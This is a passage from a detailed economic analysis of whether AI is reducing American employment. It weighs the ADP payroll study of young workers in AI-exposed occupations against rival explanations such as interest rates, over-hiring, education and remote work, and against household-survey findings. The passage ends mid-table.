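Bessen also collected the figures behind a popular example of automation without job losses. American banks had 60,000 cash machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife (2015), an economics blog. Over the same period the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Bessen's main explanation, according to another blog, Conversable Economist (2015), is that cash machines let a branch operate with fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

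David Oks (2026) reports in *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. A third fewer tellers per branch and 40 percent more branches would mean about 7 percent fewer tellers. The total number of tellers instead rose, but it includes rural branches and covers slightly different years.

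Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper, but federal and state governments were also lifting restrictions on where banks could open them. The San Francisco Fed (2001) observed that banks' productivity growth changed at about the same time. The effect of cash machines on teller jobs depends on how many branches would have opened without them. If none would have, teller jobs would have stayed near 500,000, and the machines added about 27,000. If deregulation alone would have produced 40 percent more branches with the old number of tellers in each, there would have been about 700,000 tellers, and the machines eliminated about 173,000 jobs. The actual effect is probably between the two, and the rise from 500,000 to 527,000 is consistent with any point in that range.

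*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, describes how the number of branches fell rapidly over the past decade, after nearly half a century of growth, as customers moved to online and mobile banking. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phones let people bank without them. The University of Michigan's Ford School notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of teller jobs to keep falling. A study that ended in 2002 could not have been used to predict the move to online and mobile banking, however well it measured the effect of cash machines.

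### Imports, over-hiring and other rival causes

Imports from China are the best-documented alternative to automation as an explanation for American factory job losses. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets across the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To avoid mistaking the effects of weak American demand for those of Chinese competition, they predicted each area's exposure from China's sales to other rich countries. Houseman reports their estimate that Chinese imports caused a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007.

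Comparing areas misses anything that affected all of them alike, such as cheaper goods. Trade and automation also interact, since foreign competition can push factories to automate sooner. Houseman concluded that research up to 2018 offered little evidence that automation caused the sudden job losses of the 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo did attribute losses to faster displacement by automation, but they inferred it mainly from the falling share of each industry's income that went to workers, which offshoring can also lower.

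In software, the main alternative to AI as an explanation for job losses is over-hiring during the pandemic. A company that hired 120 people to do the work of 100 and later lets 20 go raises its output per worker by 20 percent without using any new technology. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks over-hiring explains the early cuts in information and communication technology. But the cuts continued while the industry's output boomed, and he takes this as a sign that AI is raising productivity. His argument gets stronger the longer the cuts continue, because cuts that correct over-hiring should end once the surplus staff have gone.

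The timing and geography of the rise in American productivity suggest that AI did not cause it. In a Financial Times analysis described in Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), John Burn-Murdoch found that American productivity turned upward in 2022, as interest rates rose and well before today's AI agents. The rise barely shows up in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where companies can buy much the same AI tools.

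A tax change also affected software companies at about the same time. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of taking it all in the year they spent the money. A company with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' pay had made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed $189,000 in federal tax at the 21 percent rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. If the tax rule was a major cause of weak software hiring, hiring should have picked up after that, although companies may have been slow to respond.

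The federal government cut many jobs in 2025 for political reasons, and lower immigration leaves employers with fewer people to hire and fewer customers. Either change can slow national job growth while output per worker in private companies stays the same.

### The St. Louis Fed's five causes

*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (Rodgers and Kassens, St. Louis Fed, 2026) compares several possible causes of the fall in employment among young Americans. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.24 percentage points. The researchers related individuals' employment in a national household survey to five conditions: job openings, job postings that asked for AI skills, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. They then estimated what employment would have been if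 one of these had stayed at its April 2023 level while the others changed as they did.

Fewer job openings accounted for the largest part of the decline. Growing demand for AI skills accounted for about 45 percent. Changes in immigration and in women's federal employment accounted for little or none of it. The shares need not add up to 100 percent, because some factors pushed employment up.

The results for recent college graduates are a reason for caution. Their employment rate fell by 3.23 points, but the five contributions add up to a fall of only 1.06 points, leaving two-thirds of the decline unexplained. The model also attributes a 2.22-point increase in graduates' employment to the contraction of manufacturing. It's hard to see how shrinking factories could help graduates that much, so this estimate probably reflects something else that varied between states.

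The AI measure counts postings that ask for skills such as machine learning. It does not record whether employers use AI to do work that graduates used to do. An employer that automates entry-level work may advertise fewer jobs, and the loss would then appear in the model as an effect of fewer openings rather than of AI. On the other hand, states where AI postings grew fastest may have had weak entry-level hiring for unrelated reasons. The comparison also starts in the month when the labor market was strongest, and almost any comparison with a peak shows a decline.

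### Missing jobs and the trend line

The largest estimate of 2026 comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 growth path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). Actual white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that path. It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall comes from jobs that were never added.

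The result therefore depends heavily on the path that employment is assumed to have followed without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than that path after 2019, the shortfall disappears. Slower population growth or higher interest rates could have had an effect of that size. The researchers name interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. But reversing a hiring spree should only return employment to its old path, so it cannot explain a shortfall unless companies cut too far.

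### Goldman Sachs's monthly estimates

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) gives a much smaller estimate, a net loss of roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. The investment bank's economists scored occupations by how easily AI could replace workers and by how far it could assist them. They found that jobs were disappearing where AI could easily replace workers, while AI's assistance added about 9,000 jobs a month. Adding those to the net loss implies a gross loss of about 25,000 a month. At the net rate, losing 1.5 million jobs would take nearly eight years.

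The bank said the April figure probably overstated the loss because it did not fully count hiring to build data centers or the extra demand that productivity creates. In June its estimate fell to about 11,000 a month. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributed the improvement to construction hiring of about 9,000 jobs a month rather than a slowdown in AI's effect on office work. The lower June estimate is therefore not evidence that displacement had slowed.

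By October, Goldman was instead using the long-run trend in the most AI-exposed industries as its counterfactual. Human Resources Director reports that employment in those industries was about 10,000 jobs below trend over three months, and that AI-related construction roughly filled the gap. The gap would look larger if the trend were based on years when technology companies were expanding unusually fast, and smaller if it included the slump after 2022.

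In December, Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 and estimated that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake because, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and attrition, while the construction figure is an estimate of growth above the industry's normal trend. The construction estimate also rose by 107,000 in about six months, roughly twice the monthly pace Goldman had reported in June. Construction may have sped up, or the economists may have revised their estimate of normal growth.

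### Output per worker in AI-heavy industries

Another way to look for AI's effects is to compare productivity growth across industries. Eric Basmajian of EPB Research grouped information, professional services and finance, the three American industries that analysts usually count as the heaviest users of AI. He found that output per worker in this group grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2022 and by about 5 percent a year after that. In the rest of the private economy, annual growth rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

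The contrast is sharpest in the information sector, where output rose by 35 percent and employment fell by 10 percent between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's analysis of public data. Output per job therefore rose by half, to about 19 percent above its earlier trend. If output had grown as much but output per job had stayed on trend, employment would have risen by about 7 percent.

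That calculation assumes the extra productivity brought in no extra customers. If AI raised sales by making software cheaper or better, output would have grown less without AI, and the number of jobs lost would be smaller. The employment figures are also provisional. Carrying the August benchmark revision forward would reduce the fall in jobs to about 7 percent and the excess over trend to about 16 percent. Houseman's warning about computers also applies to software, whose quality is at least as hard to price.

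Economists at the Kansas City Fed compared AI use with productivity across all industries. Industries where more firms used AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained only about 19 percent of the variation in that growth. It explained less than 3 percent of the differences in how much industries contributed to the national pickup in productivity growth. Manufacturing contributed more to the pickup than the information sector did, although fewer of its firms reported using AI.

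Research by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs suggests that the timing of all these estimates matters. He found that routine jobs, such as clerical and machine-operating work, held a stable share of employment while the economy grew, then fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that across 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Employers may therefore be postponing cuts that AI already makes possible. If they make those cuts in the next recession, when output is falling, the decomposition will attribute many of the lost jobs to weak demand.

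## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Payroll records list each worker's age, job title and employer, so they can reveal effects on particular groups that don't show up in industry totals. The best-known study using them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first circulated in August 2025 and revised a year later. Its main result is a 19 percent employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed occupations and their less exposed peers. Much of the later research on AI and jobs tries to confirm this gap or attribute it to something other than AI.

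### The ADP panel

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's records of full-time workers under 70 at companies that paid staff through ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. A smaller panel of companies present since January 2018 covers the years before the pandemic.

ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to official occupations. The researchers gave each occupation an AI exposure score from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated each occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least 50%, and half as much if that would require extra software built around the model. The researchers then sorted the occupations by score into five groups, or quintiles. Janitors and plumbers are in the least exposed quintile, registered nurses and truck drivers in the middle one,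 and software developers in the most exposed.

### The six findings

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent across the panel and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed quintile.

The researchers' second finding is that the pattern changes when they split workers by age. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles rose by about 10 percent. In a regression comparing only the top and bottom quintiles, young workers in the most exposed occupations were about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed. Most of the researchers' checks on rival explanations start from that figure.

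Third, the gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study gave 13 percent and then, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 draft, 16 percent. Those two earlier figures were adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so they don't belong in the same series as the 15 and 19 percent figures.

Fourth, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations comes from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so a wave of layoffs cannot explain the gap.

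The fifth finding uses data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about a further 10 percent for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use was more weighted toward handing tasks over. Collaborative use had no clear relation to young workers' employment and a small positive relation to that of workers in their forties. This is the study's best evidence that AI caused the decline, because higher interest rates would not obviously reduce employment more in occupations where people delegate to a chatbot. The finding is hard to reproduce, however. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar comparison with government household data. Their result was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule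 out no difference.

Base pay barely diverged between more and less exposed occupations. The data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that AI could affect most.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call these patterns descriptive and write that the data alone cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed occupations pay more, employ more graduates and suit remote work better than other occupations, so anything that hurts office work will look like an effect of AI exposure. ADP also does not disclose its clients' identities, so the researchers could not check which companies had adopted AI. Instead, they compared states by how much their residents use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states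 that use it most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The states with the heaviest use probably include those with the most technology companies, so this comparison may partly reflect the slump in technology hiring.

### From a 19 percent gap to a number of jobs

The gap is a ratio of two growth rates. Start with 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the first group has 89 and the second 110, and 89 / 110 = 0.81, which is 19 percent short. The number of missing jobs depends on how the exposed group would have grown without AI:

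| Exposed group's growth without AI | Expected workers | Actual workers | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as less exposed young workers | 110 | 89 | 21 (19%) |
| Same as the whole panel | 106 | 89 | 17 (16%) |
| None | 100 | 89 | 11 (11%) |

A gap can also appear when no jobs disappear. Suppose 5 of the 100 exposed workers take jobs in the less exposed group. The groups now have 95 and 105 people, and 95 / 105 = 0.905, a gap of 9.5 percent, although all 200 people still have jobs. The measure counts each of the 5 twice, as a loss in the exposed group and as a gain in the comparison group.

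Young people taking jobs in less exposed occupations may explain much of the 19 percent. In November 2022 the two most exposed quintiles employed about 57 of every 100 young workers in the panel. An 11 percent fall removed about 6 of them, and 10 percent growth among the other 43 added about 4, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often people switched between quintiles, so the shift probably came from some people starting their careers in different jobs from the ones they would have taken a few years earlier. Even so, young workers did badly compared with the panel as a whole, which grew by 6 percent.

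Meng and Chen found a clearer case of a gap opening without a fall in employment. In the household survey, about as many 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the most exposed occupations between July 2025 and September 2026 as in the first ten months of 2022. The gap opened because young people's employment grew by about 8 percent in other occupations, and older workers' employment grew in the exposed ones.

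### The Census Bureau's hiring records

The strongest support for the ADP pattern comes from government records. In *You're (not) Hired*, an April 2026 Census Bureau paper, Tucker used the wage reports that employers file with state agencies. These records identify each worker's industry but not occupation, as the Washington research group Equitable Growth points out, so Tucker compared industries within states. A receptionist at a software company therefore counts as exposed to AI, while a programmer at a supermarket chain does not. This misclassification probably makes the measured difference smaller than the true one.

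Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these industry and state combinations, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring of young people, which began immediately.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because employment had shrunk. Suppose an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year. If it then hires only 35 a year and its young workforce shrinks to 88, the hiring rate returns to about 40 percent even though five fewer people are hired each year.

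AI does not easily explain the immediate drop in hiring, because few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else may have changed at the same time. Tucker also found some evidence that trends in the exposed industries had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

### Interest rates

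Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher interest rates are the most plausible cause of the fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They note that almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to outside software developers only that March and did not launch a version for companies until August. Using 238 million online job advertisements, the two economists found that openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

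A general hiring freeze can also look like discrimination against the young in payroll records. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, its 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25 percent, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size, because each one gains as many people from the group below as it loses to the group above.

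A fall in the ADP figures confined to young workers doesn't prove that employers were replacing junior work. A halt in hiring would produce the same pattern whatever its cause, including AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where employers recruit for both kinds of job at more similar ages.

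Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. However, the sensitivity figures are based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected technology companies that relied on cheap borrowing.

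The researchers also point out that the gap kept widening after interest rates stabilized and began to fall. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single fall in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the size of an age group. If an occupation starts hiring 20 percent fewer 22-year-olds and stays at that level, its 22-to-25 group will be about 5 percent smaller after one year, 10 percent after two and 20 percent after four. A fall in hiring in the spring of 2022 could therefore still be shrinking the group in early 2026 if hiring had not recovered. Young people change jobs often, which would shorten the delay.

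Tucker's estimate lies between the two positions. Exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to interest rates on average, but rate changes through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. The rest could come from AI or other causes.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the gap, exposed occupations should not have started to decline before ChatGPT was released. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested this with monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. They divided the number of claimants from each broad occupation group by the number of people employed in it. Workers in exposed occupations normally claim much less often than others, but that advantage began to shrink early in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Their unemployment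 risk then leveled off instead of rising faster as AI spread.

The narrowing also followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate closely. When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of the interest rate to differ by AI exposure, the extra risk in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 went from large to insignificant. This is a strong reason not to treat the launch as a clean dividing line. The result doesn't show that interest rates were the cause, since rates rose steeply once and then stayed high, and anything else that began in 2022 and lasted would track them too.

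Unemployment claims also miss the main subjects of the Stanford study of ADP payroll records. Someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, so employers could stop hiring graduates without any rise in claims. Flat claims after 2022 are therefore compatible with the study's finding that employers adjusted by hiring less.

Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare the classes of 2021 and 2022 with earlier classes at the same point after graduation. The newer graduates were already underrepresented in the most exposed jobs before ChatGPT appeared. They were underrepresented in well-paid jobs too, so the problem was broader than AI exposure. The longer job searches of recent graduates in exposed jobs were less informative, because the difference narrowed, though it did not reverse, when the researchers followed every class for the same length of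 time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT, but they argue that the earlier movement was a pandemic boom and its reversal. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its old level by November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it. A correction of pandemic hiring should have stopped near the old level. This is a persuasive argument that over-hiring isn't the whole explanation, but it relies on the two years before the pandemic having been normal.

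The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. This makes it less likely that the main cause is over-hiring in technology or the 2022 change in how companies deduct developers' pay.

### Education

Education shrinks the estimate more than any other rival explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. In the larger panel that starts in 2021, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

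Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why education is related to the decline. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment removes a confounder and the smaller figure is better. But if AI is replacing graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect and the larger figure is better. No statistical test on these data can decide between the two explanations, because there are no low-exposure graduate occupations to compare with. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates.

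The evidence is mixed when occupations are split by education. Where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. A general slump in the graduate job market would produce this pattern, and Frank and colleagues interpret the effect of the education adjustment in the same way. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, the most exposed occupations shrank while the least exposed grew, which a graduate slump cannot explain. This difference extended to workers up to age 30.

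### Remote work

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new employees learn less when their colleagues are at home. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais have studied what workers gain from being near their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler used LinkedIn-style profiles and job advertisements to test whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. They found that most of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

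Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and got the opposite result. In occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the share of junior hires was about 1.1 percentage points lower in 2025, relative to 2019. Adding remote work to the model increased the difference to 1.5 points. The researchers attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the data, but the studies also define junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by age. For 2018, well before generative AI, the same model gives a difference of 0.6 points relative to 2019, so ordinary fluctuation could account for more than a third of the 2025 figure.

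A simpler check supports the Stanford side. The gap also appears in occupations that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, and remote work cannot have harmed the training of people who were in the office.

### Young workers after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen asked whether the same industries had lost young workers in the same way before AI could have been involved. They used the same Census records as Tucker, limited to the 21 states with data going back far enough, and applied today's exposure ranking to every period. They measured how young workers' employment changed in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. The table gives log changes multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes when small.

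| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young workers' relative decline | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The relative decline is almost the same in all three periods. Young people in these industries evidently fare worse after downturns even without language models, so a gap of this size is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

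The recent period is harder to dismiss than the first two, which followed recessions when older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. The country had no such collapse after 2022, and older workers in exposed industries appear to have gained slightly. In 30 earlier three-year windows outside the 2007–09 recession, the same measure was mostly between −8.4 and +8.3, so −17.8 is unusual for ordinary times. Meng and Chen's test of whether exposure itself matters gives weaker support for AI as the cause. When they randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The decline may therefore reflect changes across whole sectors, such as finance or information, more than changes in the particular industries that AI could affect most.

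### Comparisons inside the same firm

Firm-by-month controls, the strictest adjustment in the ADP study, give each company its own baseline in each month, so the estimate compares young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same company at the same time. If a company with 50 young workers in each kind of job loses a customer and cuts both groups to 40, the controls account for the whole fall, and the estimated effect of exposure is zero. If it cuts only the exposed group to 40, the estimate is a 20 percent relative fall.

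The controls remove anything that affects a company's young workforce evenly, such as weak sales, expensive loans or a general hiring freeze. They don't remove anything that affects exposed jobs specifically, such as a retailer postponing software projects because borrowing is expensive while its warehouses stay busy, or moving its programming to India. The controls can also remove part of AI's real effect. If an accounting firm uses AI to handle the same work with fewer people and hires fewer cleaners and receptionists as a result, the estimate includes only the difference between the groups. A small software company with young staff in only one exposure quintile contributes nothing to the estimate.

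With these controls, young workers' employment in June 2026 was about 7 percent lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, and about 11 percent lower in the second most exposed. Both are well below the 18-point gap without the controls, though the two calculations weight firms and occupations differently. It would be odd if the second most exposed quintile had lost more than the most exposed, and the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that it did.

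The within-firm estimates also changed when the researchers improved their matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated fall in the most exposed quintile shrank from about 12 percent to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The figure for the second most exposed quintile rose slightly. The researchers could not fully reproduce their original estimate of 13 percent.

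In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that with firm-by-month controls the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably came at least partly from other causes. A start in 2024 fits the spread of business AI tools much better than a start in late 2022, but it conflicts with the simple account in which young workers' employment turned down when ChatGPT appeared. They also made this estimate before the data changes.

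### Who is missing from the payroll sample

The main panel contains only companies that survived and stayed with ADP for the whole period. Their employment grew by 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the national rate of 3.1 percent. When the researchers let companies enter and leave the sample, total employment fell by 3.7 percent, partly because companies that switch payroll providers disappear from the records even if they cut no jobs. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers was similar in both samples. But large companies and manufacturers are overrepresented, and very few of the firms have fewer than 10 employees. If young programmers have moved to start-ups, the panel would include the losses at their old employers but miss many of their new jobs.

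Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled many of the gaps from the same person's earlier records, or from later ones when there were no earlier ones. They write that their findings did not result from this choice, and the pattern does appear with every method they tried, but the size of the fall depends on the method. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 8 percent with no filling and by 12 percent with their preferred method. One likely reason is that filling from later records can add people to the early months but not to the last one, which has no later records yet. That would make employment seem to fall further, although it would affect all the quintiles to some extent.

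The ADP gap is also larger than the one in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed quintile in the ADP panel. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Limiting the survey sample to full-time employees, like those in ADP's records, hardly changed the result.

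The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where ADP shows a gap of 23 points and the survey 21. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed young workers gaining 25 points on the least exposed, while ADP shows them losing 7. Part of the difference comes from new population weights that the Census Bureau introduced in 2024, when it revised its estimates of immigration. Without any weights, the survey's 25-point gain roughly halves and its overall gap widens from 2 points to about 5, still far below ADP's 13.

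## Why studies of AI-exposed occupations disagree

ADP's payroll records show young workers in AI-exposed occupations falling well behind their peers, but most studies of the government's household survey find little or no difference between exposed and less exposed workers overall. The survey's records are public, so several research groups have used them to study nearly the same question, each with its own AI exposure score, comparison group and end date.

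### Studies that find little or no decline

The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, updates its analysis regularly. Its first edition, in October 2025, examined the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. The researchers wrote in a post for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. Instead, they found a broadly stable labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In its October 14, 2026 update, the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*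 (2026).

Young workers in an occupation can lose many of their jobs with little change in the occupational mix. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 100,000 workers are bookkeepers, and 100 of the bookkeepers are under 26. If 20 of those 100 jobs disappear, young bookkeepers have lost a fifth of their jobs, but bookkeepers' share of all workers falls only from 1 percent to 0.98 percent.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, compared unemployment rates across five groups of occupations. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labor force or switch to less exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with other exposure scores, five in all. Under two of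 the five, unemployment rose by 0.2 or 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) describes a study of his own that also found little effect on overall employment. Chandar, one of the three economists behind the ADP study, writes that the household survey led him to expect a minimal effect, and that the ADP records changed his mind about young workers but not about the workforce as a whole.

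Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, scored occupations' exposure to AI based partly on what people do with Claude. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose occupations scored zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed quarter, but the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, which would be enough to reveal a white-collar recession in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 percent.

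### Losses among the young and gains in whole industries

The household survey does show some weakness among young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result is barely statistically significant. They found no such drop among older workers.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, reports a similar result. Among 20- to 24-year-olds, the share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other age and exposure groups rose or held roughly steady. Layoffs of young exposed workers did not increase. The decline came mainly from fewer people moving directly into these jobs from outside the workforce. Even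 if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

Kaymak's 2026 Cleveland Fed commentary, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, contradicts the studies that find no effect on unemployment. It finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are not losing or leaving their jobs faster than before, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

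Makridis and Johnston found that employment was higher where industries were more exposed to AI. They used government records that cover more than 95 percent of American employers and scored each industry in each state for AI exposure, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. They compared growth from 2017 to 2024, controlling for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. Industries with one standard deviation more exposure had about 10 percent higher output and 3.9 percent higher employment by 2024. Employment rose where AI assists workers but did not change significantly where AI can do the tasks alone.

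These gains began in 2021, so it is hard to credit generative AI with all of them. Makridis and Johnston point to early business tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but GitHub offered Copilot only as a limited preview that year. The pandemic boom in office work may also have contributed. The study's controls would remove the effect of a national software boom, for example, but not of one that was stronger in the states where software companies employ the most programmers.

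### How researchers build exposure scores

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. Capability scores rate what AI could do with those tasks. The best known is the one by Eloundou and colleagues, which the ADP and Dallas Fed researchers used:

score = (tasks AI alone could make at least twice as fast + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) / all tasks

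An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 of the first kind and 6 of the second, scores (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55. Human annotators produced one version of the ratings and OpenAI's GPT-4 another. Eckhardt and Goldschlag mainly used a different score, by Felten, Raj and Seamans. For that score, about 2,000 online gig workers judged how closely various uses of AI relate to the human abilities that each occupation requires. Neither score distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them.

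Usage scores also account for how people use AI. In the Anthropic Economic Index, a program matches each conversation with Claude to the closest O*NET task. Massenkoff and McCrory started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible and kept those that appeared often enough in work-related conversations. They counted a task fully if people handed it over to Claude and half if people worked through it with Claude, then averaged the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. The resulting score can be far below the capability score. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covers 33 percent.

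The two kinds of score disagree most about clerical work. By capability, office and administrative jobs are almost as exposed as computing jobs, with 90 percent of their tasks feasible. By usage, they look quite different, because office workers use Claude much less than programmers do. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared occupations' shares of American jobs with their shares of Claude use:

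| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer Claude conversations | Share of business use through Claude's programming interface |
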